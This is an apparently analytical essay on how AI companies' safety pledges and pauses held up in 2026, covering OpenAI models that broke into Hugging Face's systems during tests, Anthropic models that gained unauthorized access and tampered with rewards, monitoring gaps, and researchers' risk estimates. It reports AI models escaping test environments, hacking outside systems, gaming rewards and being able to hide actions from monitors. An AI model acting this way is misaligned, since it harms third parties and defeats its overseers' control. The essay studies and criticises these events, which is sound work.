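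In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require one. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification gave outsiders no new commitment to hold Anthropic to.

### Weaker pledges elsewhere

OpenAI made its precautions depend on its rivals ten months before Anthropic did. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that the company updated its safety framework in April 2025 to allow weaker requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections. A month earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, had accused the company of "rewriting history" about its cautious 2019 release of GPT-2, an early language model. He thought a new OpenAI post on safety moved the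 company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Axios reports that in July 2026 the AI Safety Index's reviewers called these retreats "moving the goalposts" and thought they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. In 2023, safety frameworks spread from one company to the next within months, and exceptions to them later spread too.

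Companies have tended to revise their safety rules as their models approached the thresholds in those rules. Anthropic rewrote its policy when some models had clearly approached its thresholds and the company could not tell whether they had crossed them. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own framework. Within two weeks it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There were good reasons to revise it, since much of it dated from 2023, when the dangers were still theoretical. But a company can always find good reasons to revise a rule just as it begins to apply, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the new rule is better or only more convenient for the company.

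### Which models OpenAI protected

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI published findings about its own organization in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The findings show which precautions the company had been willing to take before the incident.

OpenAI protected the models its customers used with several safeguards, including classifiers and an automatic review of risky actions, but it had not applied all of them to its internal tests. It also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it used on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests in question. Staff later ran the current version of this monitor on records of the incident and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

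Some of the gap was deliberate, because OpenAI reduced the safeguards during the tests to learn what the models could do without them. But this doesn't explain why nobody was running a monitor, which wouldn't have made the models any less capable.

OpenAI also failed to act on early signs. One of its teams saw some of the unauthorized behavior in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how much it mattered, and the tests resumed after repairs. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intruder. Three days later, a security alert led OpenAI to the cause. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed what its models had done only after the FBI had heard about the breach.

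OpenAI describes these as weaknesses in how it responded to warnings and passed them on. But according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported in September that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began breaking into outside systems. If so, better procedures for passing warnings upward would not have been enough, because the warnings had already reached people who could act on them.

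Commercial interest explains the pattern fairly well. Customers notice when a product misbehaves, but they don't see internal tests, and monitoring those tests takes computing power and engineers' time. Anthropic described a similar gap in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, and admitted that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. These gaps matter for existential risk because a model could escape before any customer used it.

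OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a training run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule like this is more useful than a general promise to be careful, because an engineer who wants to stop a run no longer has to persuade colleagues who have a deadline.

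### The pauses of August 2026

On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some of its most important training. It had already said it would slow the release of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking abilities.

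Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it paused | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release, its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and much of the work involving Astra | The riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models, outside tests of those models' hacking skills and, briefly, its own hacking tests |
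| How long | Two weeks for the models meant for release; the largest run was still on hold in late August | Several weeks for most of the training; some environments were still on hold at the end of August |
| What carried on | Smaller training runs, other research and work on products | Other training and sales of existing models |
| Main changes before restarting | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more staff on safety and security | Automatic blocking of attempts to escape a test, and stronger isolation |

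OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure. The company was also in a poor position to lose time. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion.

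OpenAI's quarterly revenue was growing by about $1 billion every 13 weeks. If the pause delayed that growth by two weeks, each later quarter would bring in very roughly $150 million less than it otherwise would have. That is a lot of money for a safety measure, but only about 2% of OpenAI's quarterly revenue. Altman said that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

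The permanent cost may be larger, because OpenAI now requires its expensive monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. A company that cared only about appearances could have announced a two-week pause and skipped this expense, though it would have risked another embarrassing breach.

OpenAI had several commercial reasons to pause. Its models had just broken into another company, and it needed investors, customers and the government to trust it. It was also losing senior safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that even more researchers would have left without a pause.

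Some of the online commenters Liu quotes suspected the pause was marketing. One wondered whether other companies would learn to blame safety when a training run goes badly, since outsiders can't tell a safety pause from a failed run. That suspicion has little support in this case, because OpenAI had a well-documented breach to respond to. Another commenter asked what evidence outsiders could see that the models had met the new standard. This complaint is stronger, since OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart.

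Anthropic's pause also followed incidents that the company had to explain. Gizmodo criticized Anthropic's call for a coordinated industry-wide slowdown, saying it let companies present themselves as champions of safety without taking much initiative. That is a little unfair, because Anthropic had stopped part of its own training, though it had restarted most of it by the time it told the public.

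Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic was only the second leading developer to disclose a pause, although every major one had reported security incidents involving its models. Some people in the industry credited the two pauses to an open letter on pacing signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more encouraged, arguing that pacing requires only enough time to reach a reasonable standard of safety, not a fixed delay.

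The pauses also showed that a company's written pledge can be a poor predictor of what it does. Anthropic paused some training six months after dropping its unconditional promise to pause, and OpenAI paused some training while it was rewriting its rules. Neither company stopped building frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes both as slowing some work without stopping altogether.

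### Whether the caution lasted

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this time OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for weaknesses in its defenses, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access before resuming on October 1. A second pause within two months suggests that pausing had become a normal response to this kind of incident at OpenAI, but it also shows that the repairs made during the first pause were incomplete.

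Since the July breach, OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' activity more broadly, and by late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents. A company that cared only about its reputation might have kept quiet about some of these actions, though at a large legal risk. METR and Redwood Research, which had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year, said in October that they had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

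The delay to Astra was fairly short. By November, less than four months after the August announcement, OpenAI was selling an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first among general-purpose language models at controlling a simulated robot. The delay may have been long enough for the new safeguards, but it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would accept a delay of a year.

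### What Anthropic did before the incidents

Anthropic had taken some costly precautions before the summer's scandals gave it an obvious reason to. In February it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, after noticing that the model was trying to please an imagined reviewer. In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because new ones were arriving faster than staff could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments, and it put them back only after repairing them.

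In the same month, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Releasing few new features for a season was a real sacrifice, because Anthropic's customers can switch to a competitor in an afternoon.

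Commercial interest also explains part of this. A model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product, and a company whose models are worth hundreds of billions of dollars has a strong financial reason to protect them from theft. Anthropic also published its account of these steps after its own incidents, when it had a reason to appear careful. But the April freeze was not a response to angry customers, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders prioritize than the August pause.

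There is some evidence that the work was worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same tests. However, the company's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

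The freeze doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much, since its second-quarter revenue was far above OpenAI's. This fits the theory that a company with a lead can be more cautious. But OpenAI also paused, despite lower revenue and larger losses, so a lead can't be the whole explanation.

### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

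Hacking takes skills similar to those needed to find and fix software faults, which customers pay for. Moonshot therefore gave up something of value, though apparently not much. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Moonshot's model led its open-weight competitors in early December.

Removing the material made particular sense for Kimi because Moonshot let anyone download the model's weights from November 4. Anthropic can run a classifier on its own servers and improve it every week, but people who run Kimi on their own machines can remove any filter that comes with it. The British government's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, warns that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Teaching a model a skill it never fully learned is harder than removing a filter, although somebody with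 enough data and computing power could still do it.

This choice will last longer than most, because Moonshot can't add the skill to copies that people have already downloaded. But its benefit depends on other companies, since an attacker who finds Kimi too weak can use any stronger open model. A model that scores 81% is also still very capable at hacking, and anyone can download it.

Moonshot also had reasons to look responsible. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused it of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model and of having access to chips covered by American export controls. A gesture toward safety could have helped Moonshot's reputation abroad. Still, it could have published a safety policy, which would have hurt it much less than a worse test score.

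### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that developers of frontier models are supposed to establish:

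1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. These cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and companies should also ensure that their models don't enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
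4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Such a system might have helped OpenAI in the summer. The internal team could have noticed that nobody was monitoring the hacking tests, and worried employees could have gone to the board committee if executives ignored them. But this assumes that the checkers would have been competent and had enough access, which the two-page accord can't guarantee.

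The accord creates no new legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text allows that laws might eventually follow. Basu writes that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

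Signing the accord required little of the companies. They already had internal controls of some kind, an auditor costs little compared with a training run, and none of the four layers requires a company to delay a model. They also had a commercial reason to sign, since a voluntary agreement can make stricter regulation seem unnecessary. How much the accord lowers the risk will depend on whether companies give the auditors real access and act on the auditors' findings.

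California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, so a signatory could make some of these promises legally binding by writing the four layers into its framework. The law's small penalties would hardly deter any of the six companies, but breaking the law would be more embarrassing than breaking a moral promise. Adding the layers to its framework would be better evidence of a company's commitment than signing the accord.

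Companies also have a separate, voluntary arrangement to let the government examine some models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that companies would provide access at least 30 days before release, reportedly only for models with the most advanced hacking skills. A month's delay could set a company back in a close race. But the White House and the companies kept the details private, so outsiders can't tell what any company has given up. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

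### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Selling shares to the public can make costly precautions harder, because shareholders may punish a company that delays a profitable model. Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so postponing the offering did not mean giving up outside investment.

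Anthropic went public in November and relies on an unusual structure to limit pressure from shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and the trustees may not directly own the company's stock. In an ordinary company, shareholders who are angry about a delay can vote out the directors who approved it. Anthropic's shareholders can't replace the majority that the trust elects, so those directors can accept a loss for the sake of safety without losing their seats.

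The trust also helps check Anthropic's safety work. Since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Anthropic must brief the trust regularly and consult it before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy, although the board makes the final decision. These powers could help trustees learn about a problem before it causes harm, which would be very hard if they could only elect directors.

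The founders also have a lot of power. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's dual-class share structure, a company belonging to the seven founders controls 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's seats. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. This weakens their personal motive to put profit first but doesn't remove it, because they may still want to have more to give away.

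There is no public example of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust forcing the company to make a costly choice. The trust already existed when Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause. The trustees may have agreed with the company's reasons, or been unable or unwilling to object. The trust's powers have no end date, but the arrangement can be amended, so the protection it offers depends partly on how hard it would be to amend under pressure.

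Anthropic also faces commercial pressure beyond its shareholders, because it needs revenue from customers to pay for the enormous amount of computing power it has committed to buy. If a long pause sent those customers to OpenAI or Google, the trustees could protect the directors' seats but couldn't replace the lost revenue.

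## How researchers' public positions on existential risk have changed

Most of the people who know company safety work best and speak publicly are not becoming less worried, though one might expect them to be if the work were clearly making AI less dangerous. Their opinions are some evidence, because some of them have seen models and test results that outsiders haven't. But people can change what they say for many reasons besides a change in the danger.

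### What a stated probability means

A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% is reporting a degree of belief. She is about as confident that it will happen as she would be of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Nobody can check her estimate the way they can check a weather forecaster's, by seeing whether it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain.

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole AI industry, complained that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's figure for the risk from AI wasn't based on science or research. Ifeng's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese article about the dispute, reports that Hinton replied in the Guardian the following month. He said he wasn't predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with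 a 10% chance of rolling over. Huang is right that no one has measured the risk, but Hinton's argument doesn't need an accurate figure, since few people would get into a car with a 2% chance of rolling over either.

Two people's estimates may also refer to different events. In an October 2023 podcast interview, Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. His estimate included people misusing AI, and it could cover disasters that most of humanity survives. Hinton's estimate in the Guardian, 10% to 20%, was for human extinction.

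The estimates also cover different periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Hinton was speaking of the coming decades. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, it would reach about 27% over 30 years (1 − 0.9^3), which is above Hinton's range. But if nearly all the risk falls in the next few years, the 10-year and 30-year figures would be almost the same.

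People who agree about the risk can also give different estimates because they make different assumptions about how society will respond. Suppose two researchers agree that the risk is 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they pass strict laws, and that strict laws are 75% likely. One describes the present course and says 20%, while the other allows for the laws and says 6.5% (0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2%).

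### Researchers outside the leading companies

Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of when AI could become dangerous has changed more than his estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. He won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, spent over a decade at Google, and resigned in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. That year he put the chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity at about 10%, and he raised it a year later. Ifeng's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk. A month later he told the Guardian 10% to 20%, which is probably a looser statement of the same opinion. He once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be 10 or less. He didn't explain to the BBC why he had shortened the period.

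*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's view that an AI system, even if nobody misuses it, may work out intermediate goals that "cause it to want to get rid of people". Hinton doesn't want to rely on companies' own safety work to prevent this. In an October podcast summarized in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said that AI development won't stop, and called for a process like drug approval, in which a company has to satisfy independent assessors before it can sell anything. He thought there might be only a year or two to prepare. He no longer has an employer in the industry to protect, though his reputation now depends partly on the danger being real.

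Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. His policy demands have grown. In March 2023 he supported an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes. In October 2025 he and Hinton signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, which drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety.

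Yoshua Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that he had become considerably more optimistic over the previous year because of research at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop AI systems that have no goals of their own. The safety work that reassured him is work he leads himself, outside the big AI companies, and he needs donors to believe in it.

LeCun's position has barely changed. In a 2019 article in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model in a spying campaign, LeCun accused people of spreading fear so that regulation would wipe out open models. He trusts ordinary engineering, rather than today's safety teams, to make AI safe as it is built. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away its models, then left to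 found a company developing an alternative to language models. Both jobs gave him reasons to dislike rules written by today's leading AI companies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made his biggest change in position more than 20 years ago. In 2000 he cofounded the organization that became MIRI to hasten superintelligent AI. Within a few years he concluded that such a system would be deadly unless somebody first worked out how to give it safe goals. In March 2023 he called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and he and Nate Soares made much the same case in their 2025 book. The growth of company safety work hasn't reassured him, because he thinks the companies' methods can't work on a superintelligence. MIRI depends on donors who share his fears, and he would lose a good deal of standing if he recanted.

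### Researchers inside them

Jan Leike, who left OpenAI's superalignment team for Anthropic in May 2024, is the clearest example of a researcher who has become more hopeful because of company safety work. In a January 2026 blog post, he wrote that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable, partly because recent models were doing better on alignment tests. He was judging his own field and his employer's models, though he had already left one company when he thought it was neglecting safety.

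Other people at Anthropic are more pessimistic. Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He was defending Jacob Coxon, a colleague who resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives. Ifeng wrongly attributes Hubinger's figure of 10% to Coxon.

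OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, said his friends in the industry felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026).

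### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys give less weight to the most outspoken researchers. In the best-known one, published in January 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It worded the question about catastrophe in three ways and gave each version to a different group. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament instead had AI experts debate with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

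| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, first group | Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | None stated | 5% |
| AI Impacts, second group | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | None stated | 10% |
| AI Impacts, third group | Future AI advances cause the same outcome | 100 years | 5% |
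| Tournament, AI experts | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |

The second group's question describes a narrower event than the first group's, because people could also cause such a catastrophe with AI that they fully control. A narrower event can't be more likely, yet the second group's median was twice the first's, probably because naming a cause made the event easier to imagine. A shift from 5% to 10% in someone's stated probability may therefore reflect only how an interviewer worded the question.

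The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts argued for months with money at stake, but their forecasts hardly converged. The institute's 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts about 9%. AI achieved it. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, so the superforecasters' records are a weak reason to prefer their lower figure, and neither group's forecasts about AI by 2100 deserve much trust.

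Researchers may have become slightly more pessimistic since the AI Impacts survey, in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave extinction or similar disempowerment a chance of 10% or more. In the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers that Scott Alexander cites, over half did. The comparison is rough because different people answered, and both surveys are too old to show how researchers reacted to the events of 2026.

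### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of rival AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warn that AI progress may soon outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed for a deliberate slowdown of automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to want the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

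That evening the list had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By August 2 the list had 1,324 names, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Hardly anyone from xAI signed. Leike, Coxon, Amodei and Pachocki did, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

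The statement calls only for preparation, so people with very different views on slowing AI development could sign it. In the public comments, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

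Soares, Yudkowsky's coauthor, criticized this vagueness. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2% to 20% or above 90%, and that engineers with a similar disagreement about a bridge would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought fewer people would have signed a blunter text.

The principle predates the statement. *Coordinated Pausing* cites an earlier survey of 51 experts in which 93% said that AI companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The statement made the desire to slow down common knowledge. Jeff Klingner of Google commented that coordination becomes possible once people at every company, and in both China and the United States, can see that the others want to slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's decision to pace can depend on how likely it thinks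 its rival is to do the same, so a public list of concerned scientists at a rival company could have some effect even if the US government ignores the statement's request.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei has warned about AI for a decade, but his view of how to respond changed a good deal in 2026. TIME reported in 2023 that he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". None of them supported that year's call for a pause.

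| Date | Amodei's position |
| --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable" |
| June 2026 | Governments should require tests of frontier models, but stronger measures would be premature |
| September 2026 | Companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve models |
| November 2026 | Stopping or pausing is still "infeasible and undesirable", but slowing down is necessary |

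In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the September change: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He also says he opposed a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A person can therefore start to favor a slowdown without raising his estimate of the danger. For example, if a year's delay would have cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points in 2023 and would cut it by 2 points now, delay has become 20 times as valuable.

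His plan has three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

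Altman promised to adopt the first step too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman had already said in July that pacing was in everyone's interest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the same month that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all published similar arguments for regulation within five weeks.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei added some restrictions on his own company. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that this period could grow. If each generation of models takes 120 days to produce the next,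 a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12%. If the cycle shrank to 14 days, the same wait would double it. The rule therefore adds little delay today and would matter most if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He admits that a company in the lead has more influence on others but also speeds up the field. He thinks safety work is valuable but needs more time than the current pace allows, so he wants to slow down.

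### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and asked whether the industry should police itself. Jeong (2026), in *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들*, describes the financial motive for a slower race, which would let companies spend less on training while still selling their existing models. Start-ups would also struggle to meet safety rules that the largest companies helped to write. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, said nobody should pretend the motive was altruistic. He argued that if the companies thought superintelligence was dangerous, they could agree among themselves not to build it.

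Antitrust law complicates Sacks's suggestion, because competitors who agree to limit what they make may be breaking it. The charge also explains some companies' behavior better than others'. OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue and Musk's xAI was further behind overall, so a slowdown that froze the order of the race would hurt them. They might still gain together at the expense of start-ups and of Chinese developers with cheap open models.

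A company's lobbying is a better test of its sincerity than its essays. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that publicly praises pacing AI development while privately fighting audits wants to look responsible without being restricted. By this standard Amodei looks better than Altman, since Anthropic has supported binding rules and has now delayed a model. But a policy can protect a company's profits and still make everyone safer, so a selfish motive wouldn't make pacing a bad idea.

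### What a change of position can prove

The average opinion inside a company can shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five members of Larch's safety team put the risk at 5% and the other five put it at 25%, for an average of 15%. If three of the people who said 25% resign, the average falls to about 11%. Hiring also affects the average, because people who think all safety work is hopeless rarely apply to an AI company, and those who see no danger rarely apply to its safety team. Anthropic's high share of signatures could mean that its staff have seen more alarming evidence, that it recruits people who were already worried, or that signing is easier when the chief executive has signed.

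Employers' influence can also lead researchers to hide their concern. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but express fear in private. Almost a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, even though the statement was mild and two of their employers had endorsed it. Almost no one from xAI signed, which could reflect confidence, indifference or fear of their employer.

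Researchers may change their public positions because of new evidence or because their audience has changed. New evidence is the more likely reason if they cite something that nobody could have known before. Amodei cites AI's growing role in its own development and a real attack by AI agents. But some of the shift came before that attack. In May, his cofounder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that slowing down would likely be good if the world could coordinate it, and in June Anthropic called for an option to slow or pause (Quartz, 2026). This makes it less likely that the company was only following the public mood after the attack. By then Anthropic had also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, which outsiders could not easily have known.

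The 1,324 signatories had read about the same incidents and often talked to one another, so their signatures are not independent pieces of evidence. Growing alarm also doesn't prove that safety work is failing. Models became much more capable over the same period, and people might be even more worried if companies had done nothing.

Public statements are most informative when they go against the speaker's interests. Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, even though the company gains when customers and investors believe it can make AI safe, and his own career is devoted to that work. Leike's optimism is to be expected from someone in his job, so it should persuade outsiders less, unless the test results behind it hold up when someone without a stake in them repeats the tests.

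## How to include company safety effort in a risk estimate

Researchers who think company safety work helps rarely say by how much. Leike's optimism is consistent with work that lowers a 10% risk to 9.9% or to 5%. A rough calculation requires separate estimates of how well the work prevents catastrophe, how much of it would have happened anyway, and how much it speeds up companies' AI development. The calculation can't show which reduction is right, but people who disagree with the result can see which estimate they dispute.

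### The calculation

1. Take the probability of catastrophe without the work, P, and convert it to **cumulative hazard**, which is hazard added up over the whole period: H = −ln(1 − P).
2. Estimate the effect, the additional share and the offset, each as a fraction.
3. Multiply H by 1 − effect × additional share × (1 − offset).
4. Convert the new H back to a probability: P = 1 − e^(−H).

The **effect** is the fraction of the hazard that the work would remove if none of it would have happened anyway and nobody changed their behavior in response. The **additional share** is the fraction of that benefit that would not have happened anyway, and the replacement argument applies to this term. The **offset** is the part of the safety gain lost because the safer developer moves faster or takes more risk.

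The conversion is necessary because only hazards can be added across years. If each of two years carries a 50% chance of catastrophe, each has a hazard of 0.69. The total hazard is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe over the two years. A safeguard that halves the hazard in both years reduces the total to 0.69 and the probability to 50%. Halving the 75% directly would give 37.5%, which is too low because a world that avoids one catastrophe can still suffer a later one.

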